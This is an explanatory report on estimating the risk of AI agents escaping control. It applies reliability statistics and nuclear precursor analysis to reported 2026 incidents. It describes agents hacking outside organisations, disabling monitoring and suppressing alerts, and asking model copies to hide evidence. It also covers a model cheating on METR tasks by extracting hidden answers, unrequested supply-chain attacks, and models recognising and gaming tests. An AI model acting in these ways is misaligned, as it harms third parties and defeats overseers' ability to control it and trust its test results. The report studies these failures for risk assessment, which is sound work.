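An AI developer might reply that it can easily copy agents and run them faster than real time, and this reply has some merit. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system took one input a month and testers could process each input in a tenth of a second, they could verify it in days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But they argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the method for judging each result catches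 every failure.

More runs do not remove those doubts. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini described a conservative approach that assumes the system fails whenever an assumption behind the evidence is false. Under this approach, a developer that is 99 per cent sure its simulated runs resemble real use could not claim a failure probability below 1 in 100, even after a billion clean runs. This is too harsh, since a poor simulation does not make a catastrophe certain. But the developer still has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe if the simulation is poor, and it cannot get that estimate from the clean runs.

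Safeguards that tend to fail together can also pass a long test without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli imagined three separately written programs that vote on each action, each with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. If the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in 10 billion per hour. Suppose the true figure is 1 in 10 million because the programmers made similar mistakes. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and testers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300. A developer that relies on both a monitor and a sealed test environment could underestimate its risk in the same way if one flaw lets an agent past both.

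Some safety guidelines still used numbers despite these results. British guidelines for nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discussed left out numerical targets for software errors and relied on good practice instead, which they thought was insufficient. In 2011 they said they had not set a fixed limit for all software, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

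### When the trials are not alike

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next. That is reasonable for a flight control program that nobody alters. But AI developers replace their models, give agents new permissions and run more agents at once, so the system in the fourth year of the record may be very different from the one in the first.

Suppose the developer gave its agents access to outside servers only six months ago. In the three and a half years before that, the agents had far less opportunity to escape. If the assessor counts only the last six months, the limit rises from 0.75 to 6 catastrophes a year, which excludes almost nothing. The assessor can instead keep all four years and assume a trend. If the rate began at λ and doubled each year, the expected total over four years is 15λ. The rule of three limits that total to 3, and so limits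 λ to 0.2. The rate in the fifth year would be 16λ, so its limit is 3.2 a year. The rate could equally have fallen as safeguards improved, in which case 0.75 is too pessimistic, and four years without a catastrophe is not enough to tell which assumption is right.

Butler and Finelli noted that testers need even more data when a system's failure probability changes over time, because they must estimate it separately for each point in time. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and the only way they saw to gain high confidence in the fix was to run the altered program for a long time. A developer that retrains its model every few months doesn't run any version for that long.

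An assessor could instead count each generation of models as one trial. With no prior knowledge, after n successes in a row, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four safe generations, the fifth would therefore have a 5/6 chance of being safe and a 1/6 chance of failing. They thought even this was optimistic, because it assumes that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones, and no measure of similarity between software products existed to check that assumption. An assessor comparing two generations of AI agents has much the same problem.

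Engineers can carry a good record forward by changing little between versions and leaving each in use long enough to build up its own record. A developer could partly do this by adding one permission at a time. It is harder to do with a new model, which is usually built to do things the old one could not.

The number of independent trials may also be smaller than it looks. Thousands of agents running the same model share its flaws, and a million runs of similar tasks may test the same few situations. Applying the rule of three would treat these runs as a million independent trials, although an unfamiliar situation could expose a flaw that none of them triggered.

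### Disasters that would leave no observers

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raises a more philosophical objection to learning from a clean record. It argues that people can never find in their own past a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Their record of such disasters is clean however frequent the disasters are, so the paper concludes that estimates based on it will be too low.

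In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P over some past period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that people exist today, the probability that it happened is

P(catastrophe | people exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to about 9 per cent, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their past. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly end humanity.

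Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes this. He accepts that, given survival, the past will tend to contain fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel. He compares the case to a man who flips a coin many times to measure its bias, while his dog, which sometimes barks at heads, stays quiet. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further information about the coin. Thomas argues that, in the same way, the absence of a fatal disaster gives an observer no further information about the rate once they have counted the disasters in the record.

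The disagreement is about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or take it for granted before they look at the record. Suppose a disaster that would kill everyone has a yearly probability of either one half or practically zero, and an assessor initially thinks the two are equally likely. The probability of surviving four years is 1/16 at the high rate and nearly 1 at the low one. If the assessor counts survival as evidence, the probability they assign to the high rate falls to about 6 per cent, but if they take survival for granted, it stays at 50 per cent. Thomas seems to be right that survival counts as evidence. Someone who survives fifty rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to think the gun was never loaded, even though only a survivor could draw that conclusion.

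The dispute matters little for the developer's assessment. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards with long geological records, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. A $10 trillion catastrophe caused by AI agents would probably leave billions of people alive to record it, so Q is close to 1 and the correction is tiny. The correction could be large for human extinction, but even if Thomas is right, a few years without an extinction only support an upper limit of about 0.75 a year on the rate.

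### Errors to look for

NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that a system poses either a high or a low risk. The most common error is to read "no evidence of harm" as "low risk". A reviewer can check for this error by asking how likely the clean record would have been if the risk were high. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96 per cent if the yearly rate is 1 in 100, and 99.96 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000. These figures are so close that the record gives almost no reason to prefer the lower rate.

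The opposite error is to report the upper limit as a forecast. An upper limit of 53 per cent does not mean that the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent, because the same data are compatible with a chance of zero.

Assessors can also assume that no escape has happened because they haven't seen one. Harm of $10 trillion would be hard to miss, but an agent that had copied itself to an outside server might go unnoticed for some time if it did nothing conspicuous. How much a record without escapes shows therefore depends on how well the developer was looking for them.

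Finally, a developer may credit its safeguards with a clean record when its agents rarely tested them. If agents tried to escape in only 10 of four million runs and failed each time, the safeguards have been tested only 10 times. Even if those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds would be about 26 per cent.

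## Using smaller failures and near misses as evidence

Although no AI catastrophe has happened, some smaller events might have grown into one. Engineers call such an event a precursor, an event that forms part of a possible path to a severe accident. In precursor analysis, they count these events and estimate how close each one came to the accident. AI developers disclosed dozens of control incidents in 2026, so assessors now have events to count, but estimating how close any of them came to a catastrophe is much harder.

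### How nuclear regulators score a close call

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened and failed to close, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Because of a misleading water-level reading, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and blocked the leak. The plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the core was not damaged.

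In March 1979 the equivalent valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the reactor was running at 97 per cent of full power. The operators made the same mistake, the leak went on for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, had written internal memos about the danger after Davis-Besse, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

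The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that same year. Reactor owners must report certain kinds of failure to the Commission, and its analysts screen these reports for events that could have led to core damage. For each one they calculate a conditional probability, which is the chance of core damage given that the event has happened. They take a risk model of the plant, mark whatever failed in the event as failed, and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. Suppose only two independent safeguards were left, one that fails once in 50 demands and another that fails once in 100. The conditional probability would then be 1/50 × 1/100, or 1 in 5,000. The Commission treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

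Adding up the conditional probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and dividing by the number of reactor-years T in which the events occurred, gives an estimated rate of core damage:

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

A thousand events that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in an accident should produce one accident on average, so each event counts as a thousandth of an accident. If 100 reactor-years produced ten events scored at 1 in 10,000 and one scored at 1 in 1,000, the sum is 0.002 accidents, or a rate of 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. Adding the scores works only if every path to an accident passes through exactly one counted event. The sum misses accidents that give no warning, and it includes a path twice if two of its steps were scored as events.

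The programme's first study, published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1982, found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The nuclear industry's safety institute disputed the scores and arrived at a much lower rate. Even with detailed plant models, the two sides could not agree on how close the same events had come to an accident.

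Davis-Besse is a persuasive example partly because we know what came next. Most precursors are not followed by an accident, and nobody could have calculated from that one event that a core would melt within 18 months. But an analyst in 1977 could have learned that a stuck valve and a misleading reading could together defeat trained operators. Operators elsewhere could have used that knowledge without knowing the exact probability of a meltdown.

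### The control incidents of 2026

Investigators have studied the July break-in at Hugging Face more closely than any other AI control incident. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the AI agents took between 9 and 13 July, and the agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to such tests.

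About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to California's account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. OpenAI published an investigation in August, and outside researchers, including the evaluation group METR, examined the agents' behaviour separately.

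Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, explains that the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The breaches are therefore better evidence about how developers set up tests than about whether agents ignore limits. An assessor still needs both kinds of evidence, because an agent can escape through a human mistake.

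More incidents came to light in the autumn, some of them months after they happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes several of these incidents.

| When it happened | What happened | How it came to light | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Google's Gemini breached three companies | Google confirmed it about four months later | TechRadar |
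| May and August | An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website instead of a practice copy | Anthropic reported it to the government and disclosed it in October | Hoefer |
| June | OpenAI models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites | OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach | IBTimes UK, TechRadar |
| 18 July | An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic detected it after 72 days | TechRadar |
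| 20 September | An OpenAI agent allegedly left its test environment during training and used an outside chatbot | OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours | IBTimes UK |
| Autumn | An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them | OpenAI disclosed it on 18 November | Hindustan Times |

Because of long reporting delays, a count for the latest few months is almost certainly too low. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has claimed for yet, so they set money aside for them. An assessor who counts a year's incidents the following January should expect the total to grow, and should date each incident by when it occurred.

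### What 10 runs in 122 can tell an assessor

Most of these incidents have no denominator, such as the number of runs in which an agent could have done the same thing. A study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, provides one. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in the study took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 4 to 15 per cent.

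That interval covers only chance variation in that set of tests. Applying the rate to the hypothetical developer's million runs a year would be a mistake, because evaluators often choose tasks that might provoke bad behaviour, whereas customers mostly ask for ordinary work. Suppose all 10 cases came from one type of task, which made up half of the test runs but only 1 in 1,000 of customers' runs. The rate for that type of task would be 10 in 61, and the developer should expect about 160 unauthorised actions a year instead of the 82,000 implied by the overall test rate.

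The tested system may also differ from the released product. OpenAI attributed the July break-in mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards, according to IBTimes UK. But a released product may not be safer in every respect, because customers give agents access to real accounts and leave them to work for long periods, perhaps with less supervision than in a test. "Unauthorised action" can also mean anything from opening a forbidden page to breaking into a company, so a single percentage mixes trivial cases with serious ones. The 10 runs show that the agents in the study could act outside their limits, and that they did not have to be rare exceptions to do so. To estimate the rate in real use, the developer would have to sample its own agents' work.

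### The definitions of October 2026

Counting smaller failures and near misses requires a rule about what to count. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test advanced agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order requires it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

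NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards must be ones that set the scope of the task or secure human oversight, but they can be implicit, so breaking an unwritten rule can count. The incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

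Under these definitions, the visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer notes. The email scripts are harder to classify. They were an incident if writing them was already a significant breach of the operator's limits, but a near miss if only running them would have been. Two developers could reasonably classify such cases differently, and their yearly counts would then differ even if their agents behaved identically.

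The agencies exclude actions that an adversary directed, including those an agent takes because an outsider hid instructions in a web page (a prompt injection) or because someone deliberately built a hidden trigger into the model. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without any hacking.

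Excluding prompt injections is mostly sensible for the developer's purposes. Its definition of escape leaves out a stolen model that obeys the thief, and an agent that obeys a hidden instruction is similar. But an attacker might start something that they can't stop either, leaving the agents outside everyone's control. The developer should therefore list prompt injections separately and check whether the agents ever went beyond the attacker's instructions.

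More important for precursor analysis, a near miss under this definition is an event that nearly became a control incident, and it may have been nowhere near a catastrophe. The agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work and suggest that severity depends on factors such as the agent's actions and their impact on systems. Such a score would mainly reflect what happened, while a precursor score reflects what could have happened next. Davis-Besse in 1977 would have scored low for damage but high as a precursor.

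### Incident reports as data

After meeting any legal duties to report, developers may also voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and NSA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that these reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and why they happened. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Reports under California's SB 53 cover a narrower set of events.

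NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides presented at a workshop in May, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Such an exchange could have carried the Davis-Besse warning to Three Mile Island. Estimating a rate, however, requires reports that follow one rule, which nuclear regulators get because reporting is compulsory. Participants in the same workshop asked for common report formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST published its account of the workshop in November, and the accompanying bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists incident information sharing among the activities still to come. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response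 Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering adding a part to its incident-response guide to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

For now, the number of incidents depends heavily on who is counting. The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by mid-November but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and the state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and more than 80 across the industry. The complaint's similar figure is for OpenAI alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a September Axios report that OpenAI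 and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

If the complaint is right, the public had heard of only about a third of OpenAI's incidents. Multiplying a public count by three would not correct for this, because the missing incidents may be of a different kind. A hacked company can disclose the incident on its own, as Hugging Face did, but an incident that stays inside the developer becomes public only if the developer reports it. About half of the roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and the share among all incidents is probably lower.

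Disclosure has also increased. Cross counted five known cases from July and August, and by October the Mitiga executive had counted roughly 30. Part of this sixfold increase reflects companies searching their old records, since several of the later disclosures concerned events in May, June and July. If a developer has 60 incidents every year and finds 10 per cent of them in the first year and 50 per cent in the second, its count rises from 6 to 30 although its agents have not changed. A developer with good monitoring will report more incidents than one with poor monitoring, so treating a low count as a sign of safety rewards poor monitoring.

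Legal risk makes candid reporting harder. As Hoefer points out, a report that helps others prevent the next incident may also help a plaintiff show what the company knew and when. California's lawsuit already uses the number of incidents that OpenAI gave to its investigators, and other companies may respond by disclosing less. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them. AI developers have no comparable arrangement at the national level. Without one, an assessor should expect outside counts of incidents to be incomplete, particularly where a report would embarrass the company.

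### Turning thirty precursors into a probability

The hypothetical developer can count precursors more accurately than an outsider because it can see its own records. Suppose it logs 30 in a year. Let p be the average chance that a precursor leads to the scenario the developer has to assess, the escape and $10 trillion of harm. If p is small, the probability of a catastrophe that year is about 30 × p.

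| Judged chance per precursor | Probability of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3% |

The developer observed the 30 incidents but had to judge p, and the result depends mainly on p. If the 30 incidents are treated as a chance draw from a steady rate, the 95 per cent interval for that rate is about 20 to 43 a year. That is an uncertainty of roughly a factor of two, while the judged values of p in the table differ by a factor of 100. An assessor who reports "3 per cent, based on 30 incidents" leads readers to think that the 3 per cent came from the incident data.

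The record can't settle what p is either. Four years at this pace would give 120 precursors without a catastrophe, so the rule of three would put the upper limit on p at 1 in 40. At 30 precursors a year, the upper limit stays at 0.75 catastrophes a year, as with counting runs. Counting smaller events improves the estimate only if the assessor has other information about how they could develop, which nuclear analysts get from their models of the plant.

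For AI agents, part of that information can come from the incidents themselves. If staff had regained control within a day in 27 of the 30 cases, the developer could roughly estimate that this safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. Unlike reactor operators, developers can also repeat an incident. The agencies suggest replaying an agent's recorded actions to check that stronger controls would have caught them, according to National Law Review. A developer could also run the agent many times from the same starting point, in a sealed copy of the environment, to see how often it gets further than it did the first time. However, participants in the NIST workshop warned that AI incidents are hard to reproduce, because a system may behave differently under similar conditions. Replays also cannot show how often an escape would lead to $10 trillion of harm.

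Giving all 30 precursors the same score also hides where the risk comes from. The invented scores below show how an assessor might separate the cases.

| Type of precursor | Number | Judged chance of catastrophe | Contribution to the yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeded its task inside the test environment | 24 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0024% |
| Agent reached an outside system | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
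| Agent reached an outside system and disabled its monitoring | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

The total is about 0.11 per cent, and one event accounts for 93 per cent of it. Missing that event would reduce the total by a factor of more than ten, whereas the total would barely change if all 24 minor events were missed. The developer should therefore spend most of its effort on finding and scoring the worst cases, even though changes in minor ones are easier to chart.

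Under either NIST's framework or the EU's Code, the developer can record the number of precursors, such as near misses, as incident data, but it should label the chance that a precursor leads to the larger failure as expert judgement.

### Whether small breaches lead to catastrophe at all

The example so far assumes that the control incidents are precursors, which some people would deny. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents could get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls talk of rogue AI "science fiction fantasies" and argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable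 because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Both accounts can be true, since a foreseeable accident can still be a warning, but they suggest different scores. If the cause was mostly one company's poor test environment, better engineering should prevent most repetitions, and the incident reveals little about developers with stronger defences. If capable agents tend to exceed their limits whenever that helps them finish a task, the problem will recur wherever people use them. OpenAI defends itself with the second account. Its spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at other companies support that account, though Anthropic's explanation of its own breaches shows that OpenAI was not the only company with faulty test arrangements.

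Neither explanation shows how harm could reach $10 trillion. As far as Hugging Face's investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. An agent with such a narrow goal might have no reason to hide from its developer or do more damage once it had the answers. If so, a thousand such incidents would be reason to expect many more break-ins but perhaps no catastrophe.

After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a review panel found that BP had used its personal injury rate to measure how well it was controlling the risk of major accidents. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so the improving injury rate gave BP false confidence about the risk of an explosion. An AI developer that counted every minor case of an agent disobeying instructions could similarly underestimate or overestimate the risk of a major failure.

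Russell told an audience in November that the loss-of-control events so far had happened in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets", the Hindustan Times reports. An agent with a narrow aim could do great damage there if it needed control of important systems to reach that aim. The California complaint alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. When an agent disables a monitor, for whatever reason, people have less chance of stopping what it does next.

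The best way to judge whether an incident is a precursor is to identify which steps of a severe scenario it contained and which safeguards remained. For the developer's agents, the steps might be leaving the test environment, obtaining outside computers, continuing to run after staff try to stop them, and causing harm on an enormous scale. The false police tip contained none of these steps, except perhaps in a weak sense. The July agents left their environment and gained access to outside servers, but no public account shows that they kept running where no one could stop them.

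The developer can average the two views, weighting each by how likely it thinks that view is. Suppose it gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that its incidents are true precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and an 80 per cent chance to the view that they have no chance of leading to one. The average is 0.2 × 3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent a year. All of that comes from the view the developer considers less likely, so the entry should state both views and their weights as well as the average. If the developer then caught one of its agents copying itself to an outside server, it should revise the weights far more than if it logged another thirty agents that had merely overstepped their tasks.

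## Testing for dangerous capabilities and behaviour

A developer can test an agent before it causes harm by putting it in a controlled setting, giving it a task that resembles one step towards a disaster, and recording what happens. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when pushed to do its best, for example whether an agent can rent a server and start a copy of itself there. A propensity test measures how often the system does such a thing without being told to. Neither measures harm, but they stand in for the missing harm data because an agent can cause a catastrophe only if it is able to take the steps that lead to one and actually takes them.

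For a single task, the two kinds of test correspond to two factors:

P(agent copies itself out) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

If either factor is practically zero, harm cannot occur through that path. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June and concentrated on capability because it considers this the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It expects alignment, roughly whether a model's aims match what its developers intend, to matter more as capabilities improve.

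### From a score to a risk

A score measures how one version of a model did on one set of tasks. An assessor has to make four assumptions to draw a conclusion about risk from that score.

| Assumption | What it means for the developer's agents | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort | The agents did as well as they could | Poor tools, too little time, refusals or deliberate underperformance |
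| Realistic setting | They would act the same way with real servers and real accounts | Simplified targets, or a model that recognises the test |
| Coverage | The tasks include every skill and temptation that matters | A route to escape that nobody tested |
| Stability | The agents in use stay like the ones in the test | Retraining, new tools or new permissions |

Refusals are the easiest of these problems to deal with. A model that refuses to copy itself may still be able to, so evaluators ask for versions with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report released with the model, describes how Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign.

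The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the separate skills that a system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power and moving a model's weights to another machine. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported that success rates on these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. Because the tests cover each skill separately, this doesn't mean that a model could replicate itself in 60 per cent of attempts.

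Suppose replication takes four steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 60 per cent of the time completes all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. If it can try each step up to five times, it completes all four about 96 per cent of the time. But an agent that scores 80 per cent on three steps and zero on the fourth also averages 60 per cent, and it never replicates. The assessor therefore needs the score for each step and an estimate of how many tries a real setting would allow.

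### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure of capability is the 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a horizon of 11 hours does not mean that the model works for 11 hours.

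Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these cases.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
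|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The longest tasks in the test take people about a day, so both of the higher estimates extrapolate well beyond them.

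METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. An assessor who cited the 11.3 hours as the reason for this conclusion would misreport METR's reasoning.

The right treatment depends on what the assessor wants to know. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who needs the work done properly. For someone assessing loss of control, the cheating is probably more informative than any of the three horizons, because a model that breaks into the answer key has disobeyed instructions and shown a skill that an escaping agent could use.

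### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026, AISI reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra, the successor to Sol. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the task. AISI simulated the whole environment and ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, switched off. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports that Astra also created fake identities, and that it sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without a human's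 approval.

OpenAI found the reverse in its own tests. In realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or getting round controls.

The results are compatible, partly because the settings were so different. The rate of completed attacks also depends on both skill and inclination. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 42 per cent of runs and succeeded in 15 per cent of those attempts, for a completion rate of 6.3 per cent. If Astra attempted one in 36.5 per cent of runs and succeeded in 80 per cent of those attempts, its completion rate would be 29.2 per cent. Astra would then be less inclined to attack than Sol but would complete attacks more than four times as often. An assessor therefore needs separate figures for attempts and completions to tell whether a new model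 is worse behaved or merely more competent.

The filters are on in the released product, so neither percentage predicts what customers will see. The result is more relevant to the developer's research staff, who may run models with fewer safeguards.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between how a system performs in tests before release and how useful or dangerous it is in the real world. Several problems contribute to this gap.

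One problem with capability tests is that they become too easy. A test is most reassuring when the model fails at something simple, because an agent that can't rent a server with the instructions in front of it is very unlikely to run a hidden network of them. Once models complete almost every task, the test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a dangerous one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened at Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of an earlier system card, he objects that the autonomy evaluations are fully saturated and that the company relies on impressions instead.

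Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Over one OpenAI training run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The second figure is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The researchers also found evidence that recognising a test makes models less likely to act covertly, so models may behave badly more often outside tests than in them.

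Suppressed misconduct would be easy to correct for if models recognised few tests and recognition were the only problem. A model that behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and normally otherwise, would show about four-fifths of its true rate of misconduct if it recognised a fifth of tests, and a hundredth if it recognised 99 per cent. The assessor cannot observe the share of tests a model recognises, so there is no reliable factor for correcting the measured rate.

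Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but did so fairly openly, which METR found reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR could become more worried if future models display far fewer faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. It notes that some of the incidents OpenAI shared involved attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

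There is a sound version of this argument, even though it appears to make both good and bad results alarming. Suppose an assessor initially gives a 5 per cent chance that a model is seriously misaligned and cannot recognise a test, a 5 per cent chance that it is seriously misaligned and can recognise one, and a 90 per cent chance that it is well behaved. A well-behaved model and a misaligned one that recognises the test each have a 90 per cent chance of a clean result, while a misaligned model that doesn't recognise the test has only a 10 per cent chance.

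| Type of model | Before the test | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Not seriously misaligned | 90% | 94.2% |
| Misaligned, cannot recognise the test | 5% | 0.6% |
| Misaligned, recognises the test | 5% | 5.2% |

The clean result lowers the chance of serious misalignment from 10 to 5.8 per cent. Almost all of the remaining chance is of misalignment that the test cannot detect, so more tests of the same type would still leave it at just over 5 per cent. Reducing it further requires other evidence, such as records of what models do inside the company when they have no reason to suspect a test. METR considers it impossible to check for this kind of evasion in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because the check requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

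A model may behave differently in real use even if it does not recognise a test, and none of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed scored high on how well their results carry over to real use. Behaviour that testers did not set out to measure can also matter. AISI was comparing two simulated networks when agents took the unauthorised actions in its 122 runs.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

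Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the system card, it wrote that its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low. That assessment draws on a good deal of evidence, only some of which comes from tests of that model.

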